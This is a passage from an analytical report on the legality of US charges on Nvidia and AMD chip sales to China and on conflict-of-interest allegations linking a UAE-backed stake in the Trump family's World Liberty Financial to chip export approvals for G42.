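The Ways and Means Democrats cited *United States v. IBM* (1996), a dispute over a federal tax on insurance bought from foreign insurers. IBM had bought such insurance for goods it was shipping abroad. The tax did not single out exports, but the Supreme Court held that the government could not apply it to insurance on export shipments, because a 1915 precedent, which the Court declined to overturn, treated a tax on that insurance as in effect a tax on the export.

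*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) concerned a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo passing through American ports, which paid for harbor maintenance. The government called it a user fee, which the Export Clause permits. The Court unanimously rejected that argument for exports, because a user fee has to match what the payer uses, and the value of a ship's cargo does not reliably indicate how much harbor maintenance the ship requires.

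The 15% charge has the same weakness. If BIS did equal work on two applications, one for $10 million of H20s and the other for $1 billion, the exporters would owe $1.5 million and $150 million. A charge that varies a hundredfold for the same work is hard to describe as payment for a service.

The administration's best defense on this point is that the chips could travel to China without entering the United States, since Nvidia's contractor TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Dong acknowledges that some cases limit the clause to goods shipped from the United States, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question. This defense would not help against the fee ban, which applies to license applications wherever the chips come from, or against her separate argument that only Congress can levy taxes. For that argument, she cites *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the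 Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges that raise revenue.

### From a fee to a tariff

The administration used a different structure for the H200. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The next day, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. It also required an outside laboratory in the United States to test the chips and confirm that they were within the permitted technical limits.

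A chip bound for China therefore goes first from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory tests the chip, and then to the Chinese buyer. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, government and many other domestic uses.

The tariff gives the government a legal basis that the 15% fee lacked. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 permits license fees on imports. In February 2026, it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers law did not authorize Trump's tariffs, but said that Section 232, by contrast, does authorize duties. Dong had argued a few weeks earlier that the 25% charge was a tax without congressional authorization. The ruling makes part of that argument harder to sustain, although the case did not concern chips that are imported only to be re-exported.

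The Congressional Research Service called it debatable whether Section 232 covers such chips. The Commerce Department's investigation had found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign semiconductors. Taxing chips that stop in the country for a test and then continue to China does little to reduce that dependence. If the chips are tested so that the government can collect the money, as some news reports suggested, the administration may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", while the law authorizes tariffs as a means of adjusting imports.

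According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters reply that some chips imported for domestic use might also incur the tariff, while chips made in the United States and sold to China would not. The tariff could therefore encourage companies to make chips in America. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, though the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* may have weakened that practice.

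Collecting the money at customs also does not clearly avoid ECRA's fee ban. Supporters can argue that the BIS rule does not mention the 25%. Opponents can answer that the tariff and the rule appeared a day apart, cover the same chips and carry out one announced deal. The new route weakens the administration's position on the Export Clause, because the chips now leave for China from American soil and the Taiwan defense no longer applies. The administration can still say that it is taxing an import, but the chips need to enter the United States only because of the BIS rule. Dong considers the arrangement plainly illegal, while the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain.

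### Who could sue

A federal court will rule only if someone with standing sues, meaning someone who can show a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD pay the charges, but they have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licenses.

Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Competing chipmakers and cloud companies could lose business in China, American AI developers could face stronger Chinese rivals, and other Nvidia customers could face higher prices or longer waits. She argues that all these injuries stem from the payments, because Trump's remarks suggest he would not have allowed the licenses without them.

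That theory requires a court to predict what the government would do next. If judges struck down the charge and the administration let the sales continue without it, a competitor would be no better off. States that tax Nvidia would avoid this problem, because the charge itself could cost them money. Most states, including California, tax a share of a company's net income, so if Nvidia cannot pass the charge on to its customers, its state tax bill falls along with its income. Chinese buyers could also claim a direct injury from higher prices, but Dong thinks they would almost certainly rather pay than sue.

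Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA bars the government from demanding the payments. According to the Congressional Research Service, they asked for access to company records but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

### What the charges could have raised

In August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in one quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. The government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. But Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on August 27 that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, according to a second article in Fortune (2025). That quarter ended in July, before the government issued the licenses.

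Congress still lacked a clear account of the fee a month after the six senators' August 22 deadline. The Ways and Means Democrats asked for its legal basis on September 11, and on September 19 the Congressional Research Service described the facts as still emerging.

Sales fell far short of Nvidia's estimate. The company disclosed in 2026 that its revenue from H20s sold under the August licenses was about $60 million. The government's 15% share would have been about $9 million, but the revenue figure does not show that Nvidia paid it. Beijing had raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington cleared it for sale.

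The H200 sold better, after a slow start. MLex reported in *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) that by May 2026 BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports. Nvidia's August forecast still included no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

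| Sales to China | Revenue | Rate | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Nvidia's August 2025 estimate for one quarter | $2–5 billion | 15% | $300–750 million |
| H20, reported under the August 2025 licenses | about $60 million | 15% | about $9 million |
| Licensed Hopper chips, quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | up to about $600 million |

These amounts are calculated, not taken from payment records. The last one assumes that all the chips were subject to the tariff and that customs valued them at Nvidia's selling price. A lower customs value would reduce the tariff.

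On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Any that had followed the licensed route would already have incurred the tariff, because the importer owes it when the chips enter the United States.

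### The fee and the sales in Congress

Democrats disagreed about the sales themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo of California supported the H20 licenses but opposed the fee. Krishnamoorthi, who opposed both, planned a bill to give Congress a role in such deals. Moolenaar, a Republican, also had doubts about the arrangement. A court ruling against the fee would satisfy Liccardo if sales continued without it, but it would not address Krishnamoorthi's security objection.

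The main proposal now before Congress would restrict the sales and leave the legality of the charges to the courts. The AI OVERWATCH Act, championed by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would bar American companies for at least 18 months from selling China Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200. The bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Congress would have 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips.

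That 30-day window would give Congress limited power over a president who wanted the sale. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has generally had to pass legislation to overturn an executive decision, and the president can veto that legislation. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would instead prohibit licenses for certain chips unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving them, so either chamber could block a sale by not acting. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could also legislate on how much weight officials may give government revenue in export decisions.

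In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, Schumer, Warren and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Chinese President Xi Jinping as the two leaders met (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

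Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include the three measures in the defense bill, and that Tim Scott's endorsement on December 3 was the last approval needed. Warren supports all three. As of December 4 the bill had not passed. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defense package.

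## Financial records and timing: the conflict-of-interest charge

The charges on China sales would have raised money for the US Treasury, but in the Gulf deals Democrats also objected to money that went to Trump himself. On May 19, 2025, eight Senate Democrats wrote that the real benefits appeared to go to the president, whose net worth was growing after "Saudi and Emirati funds" bought his family's cryptocurrencies.

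Only one such transaction was public at the time. Eight months later the Wall Street Journal reported a second, in which an Emirati buyer had paid the Trump family directly for a large stake in the family's crypto company.

### How the stablecoin earns money

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer, and Witkoff's sons. Trump later made Witkoff his special envoy to the Middle East. The company issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that holders can exchange for one dollar. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, the company announced in early May 2025 that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, would use USD1 to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

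In a payment like this, the investor gives the issuer $2 billion for two billion tokens, then gives the tokens to the exchange in return for shares. The issuer must be able to repay anyone who returns a token, but until then it can keep the money in Treasury bills and other assets that pay interest. The issuer pays no interest on the tokens, so it keeps that income.

World Liberty earned interest on the $2 billion but owed the sum itself to whoever held the tokens, much as a bank owes money to its depositors, so the Trumps did not receive the $2 billion. The staff report cites a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% yield would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. If Binance had cashed in the tokens after three months, the family's share would have been about $7.5 million. In July 2025 Binance's wallets still held more than $2 billion of USD1,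 so the family's income depended on Binance's choices as well as MGX's.

The staff also wrote that the transaction raised World Liberty's market capitalization from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. That figure is the value of the USD1 in circulation, which is a better measure of the company's liabilities than of its worth.

The senators stated the Saudi purchase as a fact, but their evidence for it is thin. Their only source was a letter that Warren and Senator Jeff Merkley sent to the Office of Government Ethics on May 5. The letter's published title refers to a single Trump-linked crypto deal, and the MGX deal, announced days earlier, was Emirati. The Banking Committee Democrats' later letters and staff report on World Liberty name no Saudi buyer either. One could exist, since Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 reports $529 million from sales of another World Liberty token without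 naming the buyers, according to the newsletter writer Molly White.

### The Times investigation and Witkoff's disclosures

In September 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of the chip agreement and the MGX payment together. According to BeInCrypto, the Times said it had no evidence that either had been explicitly offered in return for the other, but raised questions about conflicts of interest. Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin then called for an investigation into whether Trump, his family and senior officials, including Witkoff and Sacks, were profiting from foreign crypto deals.

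The public case against Sacks is much weaker than the one against Witkoff. Sacks had influence over both AI and crypto as Trump's adviser on them, but the staff report does not mention him or describe any payment to him from World Liberty.

Witkoff had helped found the company. On November 18, 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Murphy asked the White House and the Office of Government Ethics about gaps in his disclosure forms, according to *Warren, Murphy Investigate Ethics Conflicts Related to Trump's Envoy* (2025), from Warren's office. No agency ethics official had signed the forms. They gave his appointment date as June 30, 2025, although he had represented the administration in high-level meetings as early as January and February. They also showed that he had sold $120 million of one holding, without identifying it.

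Witkoff's remaining share of World Liberty is important because a federal criminal statute bars executive branch officials from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. It does not cover the holdings of adult children such as Witkoff's sons. In May 2025 World Liberty said Witkoff was "fully divesting", but according to the White House he still had not finished months later. He therefore seems to have held a stake when the UAE chip agreement took shape that May.

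The other condition is that Witkoff took part in the chip deal. Senators Warren and Murphy cited reports that he had advocated for it. A person close to him said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* that he was briefed on the G42 negotiations as envoy but was not involved in them. White House Counsel David Warrington said Witkoff followed the ethics rules and stayed out of official matters that could affect his finances. Calendars, emails and any ethics waiver would help settle the disagreement. The senators asked for information about waivers by December 1.

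### The sale of 49% of the company

On January 31, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal four days before Trump's January 2025 inauguration to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The buyer was an investment vehicle called Aryam Investment 1, and Eric Trump signed for the Trump family.

In the staff report's account of the preparations, Witkoff went to the UAE for a crypto conference after Trump chose him as envoy, and met Sheikh Tahnoon there. About a week after the trip, two entities named Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. The signing followed weeks later.

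Coinspeaker's *World Liberty Financial $500M Deal* puts the first installment at $250 million. About $187 million of it reportedly went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs. The agreement also reportedly gave two of the five board seats at World Liberty, the president's family business, to senior executives of G42, which was seeking American chips. The staff report identifies the new directors as Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel.

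Later records support the report of the sale. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's disclosure, released on June 30, 2026, shows his entities netted nearly $263 million from selling equity in World Liberty. The form does not name the buyer, as White points out, so the connection to Aryam is an inference, though a strong one. According to WLFireside (2026) in *State of WLFI*, a newsletter critical of the company, World Liberty told a federal court in August 2026 that its ownership chain included two investment vehicles leading to the UAE. World Liberty was arguing that its foreign ownership meant the court lacked jurisdiction over a lawsuit by the crypto billionaire Justin Sun. The filing did not give ownership percentages.

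The share sale is stronger evidence of a conflict than the senators had in May 2025. It paid the family large sums, while the stablecoin brought in interest over time. It also came before every decision the new administration made about chips for the UAE.

The price might also be evidence of what the buyers wanted. Paying $500 million for 49% values the whole company at about $1.02 billion. The staff report calls the terms "uniquely favorable to the Trump family" and cites a Forbes article arguing that the deal made no financial sense for the Emiratis, but the report contains no valuation of its own. If the buyers knowingly overpaid, they probably wanted something besides the shares, though that could have been general goodwill, without any promise about chips.

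### The ten policy actions

The staff report lists ten actions that benefited the UAE after the sale. Three directly concern access to AI chips, and two more involve the chip industry.

| Date | Action | Connection to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | A government panel clears G42's investment in the American company Cerebras | Indirect; Cerebras makes AI chips |
| May 8, 2025 | The Treasury announces faster reviews for some foreign investors | None |
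| May 13, 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Direct |
| May 13, 2025 | The State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale | None |
| May 14, 2025 | Preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year | Direct |
| May 29, 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission drops its suit against Binance | None |
| October 22, 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | None |
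| November 19, 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chip sales to G42 | Direct |
| January 22, 2026 | MGX acquires 15% of TikTok's US business | None |
| February 23, 2026 | G42 says it is taking part in a State Department effort to protect AI supply chains | Indirect |

The list is a useful chronology, but some entries are weaker evidence than they seem. The staff wrote that the United States announced the 500,000-chip agreement, but that figure came from anonymous sources describing a draft. The last entry is an announcement by G42, and the TikTok entry is a business transaction that needed government approval.

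The staff also selected only events that helped the UAE. They left out that officials held up the chip sales in the summer of 2025 over possible Chinese access, and that the first permits included nothing for G42. These omissions make the pattern look more striking than it was.

The staff wrote that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The accompanying press release was less carefully worded and described the policy actions as coming "in return". The staff report supports only the weaker wording, because it draws on news articles, press releases and other public documents and cites no testimony or internal records about why officials made these decisions.

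### What the dates can show

Sheikh Tahnoon's investment in World Liberty came before the chip decisions, so it could have influenced them, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. Proving that would require knowing whether the administration would have approved the same chips for the UAE without the investment.

The favorable decisions are weaker evidence for the charge if they would have happened anyway. Four of the ten actions fall between May 8 and May 14, 2025, just before or during Trump's Gulf tour, and governments often save announcements for such visits. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, a plan Sheikh Tahnoon presented to Trump at the White House in March 2025, so the administration had a public reason to favor the country.

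The strongest reason to doubt an exchange is that Humain, a Saudi company, received the same allowance as G42 on the same day in November 2025, though no public record shows a Saudi stake in World Liberty. The administration was evidently willing to approve that many chips for a Gulf company without such an investment. But the comparison covers only that decision. The May 2025 draft would have given G42 far more chips than Nvidia had promised Humain, and the July 2026 rule that let G42 buy chips without individual licenses applied only to the UAE.

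The end of the AI Diffusion Rule is also poor evidence of a favor, because the administration rescinded it for every country, and others that had faced caps gained along with the UAE. That does not explain the separate UAE agreement two days later. Sacks and other officials said they wanted the Gulf to build on American technology before China could supply an alternative. Their estimate of China's capacity was open to doubt, but they may have sincerely believed it. Even if the strategy was sincere, Trump could also have had a financial motive.

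When BIS eased the rules in July 2026, it cited the UAE's support in that year's war with Iran. This could explain the July decision, but not the 2025 approvals.

Internal records could do more than additional dates to show whether policy or the investment explains the chip sales. If career officials had recommended the sales before they or their superiors knew of the investment, that would support the policy explanation. A message that discussed the shares and the chips together would be strong evidence that the investment played a role. It would also help to know who overruled the officials who objected and what those decision-makers knew about the stake.

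### Conflict of interest, bribery and the denials

An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could affect an official decision, even if no one proves that it did. To commit bribery under federal law, the official must corruptly seek or accept something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. That law also covers people chosen for an office they have not yet taken, so signing the deal before the inauguration would not by itself be a defense.

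Some Democrats blurred the distinction between a conflict of interest and a bribe. Senate Foreign Relations Democrats titled a statement as a response to reports of a "Trump Family Bribe from UAE Officials". No public evidence shows an agreement to trade chips for the investment. The evidence for a conflict is much stronger, because Trump's own disclosure shows large proceeds from the sale of part of World Liberty, and the reported buyer was backed by the chairman of G42. But the conflict statute that applies to Witkoff exempts the president, so for Trump the issue is ethical and political unless another law applies.

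One possibility is the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officeholders from accepting payments or benefits from foreign states without the consent of Congress. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) accuses Trump of violating the Constitution through his crypto ventures. This argument doesn't require proof of an exchange either. But its supporters would have to show that a payment for shares in a private company counts as an emolument, and that Sheikh Tahnoon's investment vehicle was acting for a foreign state. Lawsuits over payments to Trump's hotels in his first term ended without a Supreme Court ruling on what the clause covers.

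Trump says he did not know about the investment. "My sons are handling that — my family is handling it," he told reporters on February 2, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). In July he told CNBC that the presidency is so powerful that almost anything his children do could count as a conflict, as Ya Libnan's *Trump defends business dealing in exclusive interview with CNBC* (2026) reports. In November he confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but again said he knew nothing about its UAE-linked investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026).

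By November he had at least heard of them, since reporters had asked him about the stake in February. That doesn't establish what he knew when the administration made its chip decisions in 2025. Warren finds his denial implausible because his son Eric signed the deal. The signing shows what Eric knew, but not whether he told his father.

White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said there were no conflicts because a trust managed by Trump's children holds his assets. The trust may keep Trump out of daily business decisions, but he still benefits from the assets. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, defended the sale as good for the company. He said Trump and Witkoff had no role in it, and that any claim of a connection to the chip decisions was "100% false". The White House also denied a connection, and nothing made public so far proves that the sale was made in exchange for the chip decisions.

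### The inquiries and the new Congress

While Republicans controlled Congress, Democrats could do little more than ask for the missing records. Warren's February 2026 measure against the UAE chip sales, Senate Resolution 598, would not have canceled an export license even if it had passed, because a resolution of one chamber is not law.

On February 13, Warren and Andy Kim asked Bessent, who chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), whether it had reviewed the World Liberty deal. CFIUS examines foreign investments for security risks. In their letter, published by Senate Banking Democrats (2026), the senators wrote that the committee did not appear to have even known about the sale. They argued that CFIUS might have jurisdiction because the deal could give a foreign buyer control of an American business, or access to sensitive data such as customers' locations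 and passport numbers. A review could uncover the terms of the sale. But CFIUS consists of executive branch officials, and if they recommended undoing the deal, Trump would decide whether to do so.

On June 23, ranking members Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Gary Peters, Richard Durbin and Ron Wyden asked the Republican chairmen of their committees to hold hearings at which officials would explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when, according to Senate Banking Democrats (2026). Warren and Senate Democratic leaders repeated the call on July 10, after the administration eased the rules for G42.

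Warren did have a legal right to some documents. On July 23 she again invoked the ECRA right to Commerce Department records that she and Meeks had already used over the H200. This request concerned a different problem, a loophole that might let Chinese companies order advanced chips from foreign factories through intermediaries, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The same right could plausibly cover G42's license applications, but not World Liberty's contracts or bank records, which the department does not collect through export licensing.

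The subpoena that the Senate Banking Committee authorized for Lutnick concerns Nvidia, including reports that he delayed action against Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling. Scott can issue it only if Lutnick fails to appear on December 17, according to Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*. They describe the session as public testimony, whereas Stanciuc reported a transcribed interview. Senators could still ask about the UAE, since Lutnick's department approved the sales to G42, but the committee did not authorize the subpoena to investigate the World Liberty investment.

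Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. They will be able to call hearings and authorize subpoenas without Republican votes, and could demand the share purchase agreement, payment records and messages between World Liberty, G42 and the administration. They will also have more influence over spending and nominations, as WLFireside notes, but Trump will keep his veto and his control of the agencies that approve chip sales.

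Witnesses can resist congressional demands for records and testimony. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to examine congressional subpoenas for a president's personal papers closely, including whether lawmakers could get the information elsewhere. Sheikh Tahnoon is a foreign official outside the United States, so Congress has few practical ways to compel him to testify. If an American witness defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to refer the case for criminal contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.
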